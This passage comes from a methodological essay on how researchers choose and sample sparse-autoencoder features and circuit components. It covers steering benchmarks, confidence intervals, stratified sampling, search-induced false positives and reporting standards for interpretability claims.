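A difference in how the two teams averaged may matter more. AxBench calculates the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages over answers. The rerun averaged each of the three ratings over the five test answers first, and then took the harmonic mean of the averages. Suppose that all five answers are fluent and relevant but only one includes the concept. By the AxBench method, their scores are 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.40. In the rerun, the average ratings would be 0.4, 2 and 2, for a score of

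$$\frac{3}{1/0.4 + 1/2 + 1/2} \approx 0.86$$

The second method never gives a lower score than the first, and it gives a much higher one when a feature works only some of the time. This difference could account for much of the increase, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the new judge and instructions.

The competing methods' scores came from the original paper, so they don't reflect any of these changes. In the original test, the SAE scored about a third as high as ReFT-r1 at layer 31. In the rerun, it scored 0.387 before any filtering, close to ReFT-r1's original 0.401. If the new procedure would also have raised ReFT-r1's score, these close scores are weak evidence that the two methods steer equally well.

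### Concepts that drop out of the test

AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, and Arad and colleagues don't describe searching for replacements. When a feature fails the filter, its concept also drops out of the test. The filtered SAE scores therefore cover only some of the concepts, while the scores for competing methods cover all 500 at each layer.

The concepts left after filtering may be easier for every method. A filter based on a rise in the probability of particular tokens probably favours concepts that a few words can express, such as hair. Prompting or finetuning should also do well on those. Finding out whether SAEs had caught up would require scoring the other methods on the same remaining concepts, with the same instructions, judge and averaging.

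Filtering also leaves each feature exactly as good or bad at steering as it was. The paper does not report how many concepts passed, but suppose that 30% of those at layer 20 did. For the overall average to be 0.293, the rejected 70% would have to average

$$\frac{0.293 - 0.3 \times 0.546}{0.7} \approx 0.18$$

A user with a list of 500 concepts would then have features that steer fairly well for 150 of them and would still need another method for the other 350. The filter would help tell the two groups apart, and it needs about six seconds of computing per feature and no examples of the concept. The results are good evidence that some SAE features steer much better than others and that the output score helps identify them, but they are weak evidence that SAEs can match ReFT-r1 or LoRA on a concept the user has chosen in advance.

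If the filter had instead replaced each rejected feature with a better one for the same concept, all 500 concepts would have stayed in the test. A high score would then have supported the stronger claim, if we set aside the differences in scoring.

### When the label is wrong

A feature can also fail on AxBench because its label doesn't describe its effect on the output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) amplified features that activated most strongly on disclaimers in which a model says it is an AI. Qwen3 1.7B switched to a contemplative voice, and Gemma 2 2B began writing as "we". A judge looking for AI disclaimers would give these answers a low concept rating, even though the features clearly affect the text.

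Such mismatches seem to be common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language-model agent to write separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. The two descriptions had different meanings for 70.7% of the features where the agent found reliable descriptions of both. For example, a feature might respond to cats but promote words such as "cute". On AxBench, the agent was also better than the output-score filter at selecting features for steering.

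Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected features and also replaced their labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each site.

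On Gemma 2 9B, the selected features scored close to AxBench's LoRA result on several sites, though still below prompting. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen drew 100 features at random and tested them with their Neuronpedia labels. These scored about as poorly as in the original AxBench paper. The low AxBench result therefore seems right for typical features with those labels, while the higher scores come from a small, carefully selected group.

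The selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so better labels cannot explain the whole improvement. This advantage held without the output-score filter, and removing the filter made only a modest difference, so activity on labelled text was enough to find features that steer well. This result seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing features by how well they detected a concept did not help.

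A likely reason is that AxBench required a feature for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags that some feature matched best. Their method shows that an SAE has good steering features for some topics, but the SAE partly determined which topics were in the test. They ran prompting on the same tags, which makes that comparison fairer than copying old scores. Prompting scored higher on these tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, possibly because the tags were simpler. This supports the suspicion that the concepts left after filtering can be easier for competing methods too. The LoRA scores came from the original concepts, so the near-tie with LoRA compares results on different concepts, as the earlier comparison with ReFT-r1 did.

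### Interpretability as a selection rule

Researchers could choose features for steering by their automated interpretability scores if interpretable features also steered well. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested whether they do, using 90 SAEs that covered three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, it scored 1,000 features for interpretability, randomly sampled 100 of them, and measured how well those steered on an AxBench-style test.

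Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' average interpretability and average steering scores was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This coefficient is the share of pairs of SAEs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

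That result concerns the choice between SAEs. An appendix examines the choice between features by comparing the most interpretable tenth of each SAE's features with all the features tested. The most interpretable tenth had steering scores that were 35% lower on Gemma 2 2B and 19% lower on Gemma 2 9B, but 10% higher on Qwen 2.5 3B. Interpretability scores are therefore a poor way to choose features for steering, at least in these models.

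The study proposed a selection rule of its own, based on how much a feature changes the model's confidence in the next token. In the version it used, confidence depends only on the probability of the most likely token:

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{max}^{steered} + \log p_{max}^{unsteered}$$

If amplifying a feature raises the highest probability from 0.2 to 0.8, Δ*C* is −1.39. The rule favours features that cause large changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, it does not depend on which token becomes more likely.

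| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tested features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These gains are probably overstated because of a second round of selection. For each SAE, the study formed several sets of features, including the one to five features with the largest rise or fall in confidence. It tested each set on steering and kept the best one. The reported score therefore partly reflects this selection, and the study does not describe retesting the chosen sets on new instructions, as split-sample selection would require.

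Picking a winner can matter a lot when the sets are small. Suppose that a fifth of features score 0.7 and the rest score 0, so that the average is 0.14. If a researcher picks two features at random, tests both and keeps the better one, the expected score is

$$(1 - 0.8^2) \times 0.7 \approx 0.25$$

That is almost double the average, even without a useful rule for choosing the two. The study used sets of the same size for the output-score rule, but equal sizes do not correct for trying several sets and keeping the best. It is unclear how much of the advantage over the output score would remain in a retest.

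After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study concludes that interpretability does not predict which SAEs have the best steering features. But it compared the steering scores of the selected features with the average interpretability of the 100 random features, and the selected features might be more or less interpretable than that average. Scores based on a few features are also noisier, which would weaken any correlation. The appendix, which selects features by their own interpretability, is better evidence that the two qualities are different.

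### Steering with many features

Some methods steer with hundreds of features at once. A researcher collects examples of wanted and unwanted outputs, such as positive and negative text, ranks features by how differently they behave on the two groups, and combines the top *k* into one steering direction. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four such ranking rules on changing sentiment, reducing toxic language and handling conflicts between a text and the model's knowledge.

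When they raised *k* from 100 to 1,500, success usually rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. They also combined the 50 highest-ranked features with 50 drawn at random from those ranked between about 50 and 150. Over 32 draws, some of these sets steered better than the original top 100. The top 100 is not always the best set, although with 32 draws, a few sets could have done better partly by chance.

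The team attributes this to SAEs often splitting one concept into several similar features. One may rank high while another ranks low, even if both would steer the model in the same direction. A probe's ranking of neurons can hide duplicates in a similar way. To recover such features, the team replaced some of the top *k* with features that pointed in nearly the same direction as higher-ranked ones, giving less weight to the less similar ones. This raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking rule, but by only about 1.4 percentage points on average and 4.5 at most. Ranking features by their activity therefore has some use for steering, even if it misses some good features.

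### Why activations cannot settle the matter

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why no statistic based only on activations and outputs can guarantee a good choice of feature. Ordinary prompts show how the output responds to changes only in the directions in which the activations vary, but steering can push the model in other directions.

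Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and that on every prompt *y* is 1 and the output equals *x*. The true formula for the output could be *x* or *x* + 5(*y* − 1), since the two are equal when *y* is 1. Steering by one unit along the direction (0.6, 0.8) would raise the output by 0.6 under the first formula and by 4.6 under the second. More prompts of the same kind would not show which formula is right, because *y* would still be 1.

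In a real model, more varied prompts would cover more directions. The team's evaluation groups contained at most 11 prompts each, which is one reason that nearly all of a typical steering direction lay outside the range they covered. But a researcher who has the model's weights can avoid the problem by calculating the output's gradient, or how sensitive it is to a small change in each coordinate. If *F* is the output, *h* the activations and Δ the change that an intervention makes to them, the expected effect of a small intervention is

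$$\alpha = \text{average over prompts of } \Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)$$

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. Guo and colleagues tested this method on four combinations of model and SAE, using the probability of a particular answer as the output. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, while predictions based on a linear probe were right in only 17% to 35%. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for a feature active only earlier in the prompt.

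On new prompts, ablating features selected by the gradient had a larger average effect than ablating features selected by correlation, statistical tests or probe weights. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed that probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The team picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

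A gradient is most accurate for small changes, and steering often uses large ones, but the gradient still predicted the effects of larger steps better than the probe did. However, these tests measured only the probability of one known answer. A feature could raise that probability sharply and still fail on AxBench, where the model has to write a fluent, relevant answer that includes the concept.

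## Which samples support which claims

Claims about a network's internal units fall into five kinds: that a unit of a given type exists, that a certain share of units are of that type, that one method's units are better than another's, that particular units matter to the model's behaviour, and that no unit of a given type exists. A sample that settles one kind of claim can be almost useless for another.

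| Claim | Selection that suffices | Selection that misleads | Control needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit of this sort exists | Any, including a targeted search | A random draw that finds nothing | New texts or prompts for the unit found |
| A given share of units are like this | A random draw, or groups combined with weights | Hand-picked or top-scoring units | A count of excluded units, and a baseline for how often meaningless units pass |
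| Method A's units are better than method B's | The same random rule for both | The best examples of each | The same texts, judge and exclusion rules |
| These units matter to behaviour | Selection by intervention | Selection by activity or correlation alone | New prompts, and interventions on other units |
| No unit of this sort exists | A check of every unit | A random sample containing none | Proof that the test detects a known case |

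### One example is enough

*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* lists existence proofs as one strength of claim a paper can make. Such a claim needs one well-documented case, and it doesn't matter how the researcher found it.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a feature that represents a given concept. If only one of a dictionary's 16,384 features represents the concept, a random sample of 100 has a 0.6% chance of including it. If ten features do, the chance of drawing at least one is still only about 6%. Running the model on a sentence about the concept and checking the most active features is far more likely to work.

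When researchers search through many candidates, one may look good by luck. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this risk for claims that some small set of attention heads carries a model's answer. To test a set, they ran the model on one prompt but gave those heads the outputs they produce on a second prompt with a different answer. The test succeeded if the model switched to the second answer. They had already calculated the sets' true success rates in six small language models, so they could make the claim false by setting the required rate half a percentage point above the best set's true rate. A researcher who tried every candidate on the same 100 prompts and accepted the claim if any candidate passed would have been wrong 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the error rate was still 16%.

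A researcher can avoid this by testing the chosen set on new prompts or by using a stopping rule that accounts for the search. He et al. propose a rule that measures, for each candidate, how much better the results fit a success rate above the threshold than one below it. The rule averages this evidence over the candidates and accepts the claim only when the average reaches 20, which limits the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 1 in 20. In 3,600 trials on the false claims, it never accepted one. They then used a version of the rule on seven larger models, with a search program proposing the sets, and confirmed 220 of 223 claims. There were up to 10²⁶ possible sets, but the work required depended on how early the search proposed a good one.

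The same problem arises with single features. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) searched a dictionary of 24,576 features for ones that track whether GPT-2's answers are correct. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 1,230 features would pass by chance. The study divided the threshold by the number of features, and 307 still passed, so some features are related to correctness. But none explained more than 6% of the variation in correctness, while a linear probe on the model's activations explained over 35%. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, proposes that statisticians develop such corrections for researchers who screen thousands of neurons.

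### How precisely a random sample estimates a share

Suppose that 70 of 100 randomly drawn features are interpretable. The usual 95% confidence interval for the share *p* in the whole dictionary is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.70 \pm 0.09$$

or about 61% to 79%. Halving the width takes four times as many features. The interval also depends on the share itself, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) points out for text classifiers: with 90 of 100, it would be about 6 points either way.

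The formula breaks down when no feature qualifies, because it gives a margin of error of zero. The researcher can instead ask how large the share could be if a sample of 100 would still contain none 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 3\%$$

In a dictionary of 16,384 features, 3% is nearly 500.

These intervals account only for sampling error. Suppose the interpretability test passes every meaningful feature but also 30% of meaningless ones. If 70% of the sample passes, the true share of meaningful features is about 57%, which is below the entire interval. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Baselines such as networks with random weights help estimate how often meaningless features pass.

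A sample can also be much smaller than it looks. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* notes that the relevant sample size is the number of cases used to calculate a measure. If a measure uses only positive texts and a quarter of the texts are positive, the researcher needs four times as many texts as the measure uses. Similarly, if a study examines 100 random features and 11 are dense, its sample for claims about dense features is 11.

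### Combining groups with weights

An estimate from a stratified sample needs weights, and so does its margin of error. If *W_h* is group *h*'s share of the dictionary, *n_h* the number of features drawn from it and *p̂_h* the share of those that qualify, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h \qquad \text{var}(\hat{p}) = \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat{p}_h(1-\hat{p}_h)}{n_h}$$

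The groups can be uneven in size. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that in its GPT-2 dictionary, 2,706 features are active more than 10% of the time, 21,857 are active 1% to 10% of the time, and only 13 are active less than 1% of the time. A random sample of 100 features would almost certainly contain none of the 13, but a researcher can test them all, which leaves no sampling error for that group.

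The other two groups involve a trade-off. Suppose 80% of the moderately active features and 20% of the dense ones are interpretable, and the researcher can test a total of 100 features from these two groups. The table gives approximate margins of error in percentage points.

| Estimate for | 89 moderate, 11 dense | 50 moderate, 50 dense |
|---|---|---|
| The whole dictionary | ±8 | ±10 |
| Moderate features | ±8 | ±11 |
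| Dense features | ±24 | ±11 |

Drawing 50 of each makes the estimate for dense features much more precise and the overall estimate slightly less precise. The overall estimate also has to be weighted, because the raw result would be 50 interpretable features out of 100, while the weighted estimate is 73%.

Oversampling a small group is worthwhile when the researcher wants a separate answer for it, or when it contributes heavily to the quantity being estimated. Dense features contribute heavily to a frequency-weighted average, and units with large ablation effects contribute heavily to an effect-weighted one. If 1% of features account for half the total effect, a random sample of 100 will contain about one of them. A researcher could instead draw 50 from that 1% and 50 from the rest, then weight the results by number of features to estimate what share are interpretable, and by effect to estimate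 how much of the effect comes from interpretable ones.

The intervals are less reliable when there are many small groups. Guo and colleagues simulated intervals for a weighted average over groups as small as those in their experiments. The intervals contained the true value 92% to 94% of the time for ablation effects, but only 82% to 84% of the time for another quantity they estimated.

### Comparing two methods

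A difference between two samples is less certain than either result. If 70 of 100 features from method A are interpretable and 60 of 100 from method B, the difference is 10 points, with an interval from −3 to 23. A researcher would need about 350 features from each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

The scoring procedure can affect results more than the methods being compared. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compared three SAE designs and measured how much each source of variation contributed to the variance in scores. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw of texts accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7%. The largest gap between two designs on that model was 0.44 standard deviations, on simulation, but the same two designs differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing. A researcher who used only simulation could have concluded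 that one design was better when the fuzzing scores showed almost no difference.

Fair comparisons are still possible despite this variance, because averages over hundreds of features are much more stable than individual scores. The choice of text sample can still shift most of the scores together, however. Features in one dictionary have no natural counterparts in another, so researchers cannot compare them pair by pair, but they can use the same corpus, judge and rules for both dictionaries and repeat the comparison on several samples of text.

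### Estimating how much a set of units matters

To claim that units matter to behaviour, a researcher has to intervene on them and average the effect over many prompts. Researchers rarely fix the number of tests in advance. They watch the results, stop when the answer seems clear, and run more tests where they have found failures. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes confidence intervals that remain valid when tests are run this way.

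With this method, the researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, then calculates a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average with 95% probability, so stopping early doesn't invalidate the result. After 2,000 tests of a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version has a margin of ±0.07, compared with ±0.03 for an interval calculated once at a sample size fixed in advance. A version that accounts for how much the scores vary had a margin of about ±0.005 in tests of GPT-2's indirect-object circuits. It needed 102 tests to show that a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the model's preference for the right name, while the simplest version needed 1,875.

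When researchers concentrate on suspected failures, a plain average exaggerates how common they are. Asiaee corrects this with a weight for each test:

$$w = \frac{\text{chance of this intervention under the original claim}}{\text{chance under the sampling actually used}}$$

Suppose that one type of intervention makes up 1% of those the claim covers, and that it always fails while the others never do. The researcher notices and devotes 30% of the tests to it, choosing the other 70% as before. This type now makes up 0.7 × 1% + 30%, or 30.7%, of the tests, so the raw failure rate is also 30.7%. Weighting each of these tests by 0.01/0.307, or about 0.033, brings the estimated failure rate back to 1%. The same reasoning applies to weighting groups of features by their share of the dictionary.

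Concentrating on failures did not reduce the number of tests needed in Asiaee's experiments. Showing that a simplified network agreed with the original less than 70% of the time took a median of 118 tests with sampling that adapted to past failures and 88 with ordinary random sampling. Showing agreement of at least 90% took a median of 3,800 tests with adaptive sampling and 1,217 with random sampling. Each median comes from only five runs, but the second gap is large.

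The choice of interventions affected the results much more. One simplified network, which kept 256 of 512 units in a layer, agreed with the original 99% of the time when the test had a 10% chance of replacing each unit's value. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 69%. Only the first result would reasonably support the claim that this network preserves the original's behaviour.

### When a successful intervention misleads

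A precise estimate of an intervention's effect can still give the wrong idea of how the model normally works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, illustrates this with a model that has three activations and outputs the sum of the second and third. The activations are (2, 0, 1) on prompt A and (0, 0, 0) on prompt B, so the output is 1 on A and 0 on B. The third activation causes this difference. The first also differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. Changing the second would change the output, but it is zero on both prompts.

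Suppose a researcher thinks the important unit is the direction (1, 1, 0) and changes prompt B's activation along that direction to match prompt A's. The result is (1, 1, 0), and the output becomes 1, as if the third number had changed. The intervention works only because it copies information from a number the model ignores into one it wasn't using. Changing the first and second numbers separately would reveal the mistake.

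An intervention that has no effect is also ambiguous, because ablating a unit can fail to reveal its role if another unit duplicates it. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend measuring a feature's effect by adding the change in the SAE's output to the original activation. Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction would include the SAE's reconstruction error in the measured effect.

The location of the important units can depend on reasonable choices of method. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran 7,561 defensible versions of a circuit analysis on one model and one task, and classified each result by layer and circuit size. Two randomly chosen versions gave different results 73% of the time. Some of those differences were only in size, but 48% of the versions placed the important units in early layers and 44% in late layers. Two versions would therefore disagree about the layers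 about 57% of the time. Someone who ran a single version could report a narrow interval for the effect of the early layers without learning that another reasonable analysis would have picked the late ones.

### Showing that something is absent

If a random sample contains no units of a given kind, it can only put an upper limit on how common that kind is. Finding none in 3,000 draws would still be compatible with a share of 0.1%, or about 16 features in a dictionary of 16,384. To show that no such unit exists, a researcher has to check every unit.

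Ruling out every candidate can take less compute than it sounds. To show that no pair of attention heads was enough to carry the answer in various models, which had between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs, He and colleagues needed 100,000 to 300,000 interventions, or about two per pair. A pair that succeeds at least 90% of the time has at most a 1% chance of failing twice in a row, so two failures are enough to reject it. Testing more pairs doesn't increase the risk of wrongly concluding that none is sufficient. If that conclusion is false, at least one pair is sufficient, and the researcher will go wrong only by mistakenly rejecting that pair. In a search for a sufficient pair, by contrast, each additional candidate adds another chance of a false positive.

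For some models, checks of this kind established the exact minimum size of the circuit. But they covered only attention heads, under one type of intervention and one success threshold, so they don't show whether a pair of neurons or SAE features could be enough.

A dictionary can lack a feature for a concept that is present in the model, and a feature that exists can fail to activate when its concept is present. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one cause of such failures to activate, absorption, in which a more specific feature also carries the general concept. For example, an animal feature might not activate on "dog" because the dog feature already carries the information that dogs are animals. Before concluding that a model lacks a concept, a researcher should look for it with a probe on the original activations and check that the same method finds a similar concept the model is known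 to have.

### From one model to others

When a claim is about language models in general, each model is one data point, so a study of 10,000 features in GPT-2 has a sample size of one. Trott distinguishes describing a single model from finding general laws, and argues that most interpretability researchers aim to find general laws but don't specify which models their conclusions cover.

A further difficulty is deciding when two models have the same unit, since head 5 in one model has no special connection to head 5 in another. Trott proposes five ways in which units could correspond:

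- functional: they do the same job
- developmental: they appear at a similar point in training
- positional: they are in similar layers
- relational: they interact with other parts of the model in similar ways
- configurational: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations

A finding can carry over in one of these respects and not in another. Trott tested two of them on attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starts per size. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens), though larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. Their position was less predictable. In the smallest models, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the random start, and their position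 showed little consistency between sizes.

The timing is impressively similar across models, but partly because of how Trott measured it. Trott tracked the strongest head in each model at each step, so the result shows that every model soon has at least one such head, but not that typical heads develop alike. Trott also identified the heads by their attention patterns and did not test how they affect the model's predictions.

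Nine versions are a small sample, too. If all nine have some property, up to 28% of other random starts could still lack it, by the same calculation as for 0 of 100 features. Circuit size is one property that varies. He et al. found that GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer on the indirect-object task, while five models with the same architecture needed two. On a task about capital cities, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, but a smaller and a larger model from the same family needed three. All three models got at least 99.9% of the answers right.

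Testing more small models would not show whether a result holds in large ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in experiments on training methods, whether a result holds at a larger scale has to be checked at that scale. Researchers also cannot sample models at random, because companies and laboratories release models for their own reasons. In practice, they can name the model family, sizes and random initializations they tested, and limit their claims to similar models.

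### Proposals for reporting

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check for interpretability scores. The researcher scores the same features several times, varying one part of the procedure (by default, the random draw of texts). The scores pass if their reliability (ICC) is at least 0.5 and the overlap between lists of top features is at least twice chance level.

The reliability threshold is demanding. In the paper's experiments, none of the four scores reached it on either model with new texts from the same corpus, and the highest value was 0.35. The overlap threshold is very lenient. For lists of ten features from 250, twice the chance level means that two lists share fewer than one feature on average. A researcher who wants to publish a top ten should require much more overlap. Someone who reports only an average over many features should instead check that the average is stable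 from draw to draw.

Their reporting checklist has five entries: the corpus, how the activating texts were chosen, the number of draws, the model that wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability. It covers the selection of texts well but omits the selection of features. To know what population a score applies to, a reader also needs the rule for choosing features, the number of candidates, and the number rejected. Asiaee's checklist for interventions fills a similar gap by including the population of prompts and interventions. Asiaee also asks researchers who scan many components to correct for the number scanned or state that their intervals are optimistic.

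Lamsiyah and colleagues set standards for individual claims about SAE features and stress that these are not grades for whole papers.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description is accurate | Selected activating examples | Correct predictions on new texts, active and inactive | It also distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
| The feature predicts something | A correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new data against a suitable baseline | It holds on other data, with checks for confounding |
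| The feature is part of the mechanism | It is active at the right time | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Tests also rule out other routes and reconstruction error |
| The feature can control the output | A few successful examples | Better results than a baseline, with side effects measured | Competing methods get equally careful selection |

These standards apply to a feature that someone has already chosen. Even if that feature meets the strictest standard, it could be the only one in its dictionary that does, so a claim about features in general also needs a sampling rule.

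### Hand-picked units as a source of hypotheses

Random samples are good for testing ideas, but they often don't help researchers come up with them. In the protein model's lower-frequency sample, only 17 of 141 features passed the interpretability test, so someone studying them in random order would have spent most of their time on features with no visible pattern. A clear case lets a researcher work out an explanation detailed enough for others to test. For example, the account of the indirect-object circuit was specific enough for later researchers to find where it failed.

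Clear cases are also useful for checking a method, as the obvious amino-acid detectors were for the odd-one-out test on protein features. A case study may be enough if the aim is to understand one widely used model or one feature that someone plans to monitor.

Problems arise when the cases that suggested a hypothesis also serve as evidence for it. Suppose a researcher studies five hand-picked features and notices that each one's weak activations occur on text outside its topic. The researcher can write down what would count as off-topic, then draw 100 other features at random and test them. If 70 of them show the same pattern, the estimated share for the dictionary is 61% to 79%, not counting the original five.
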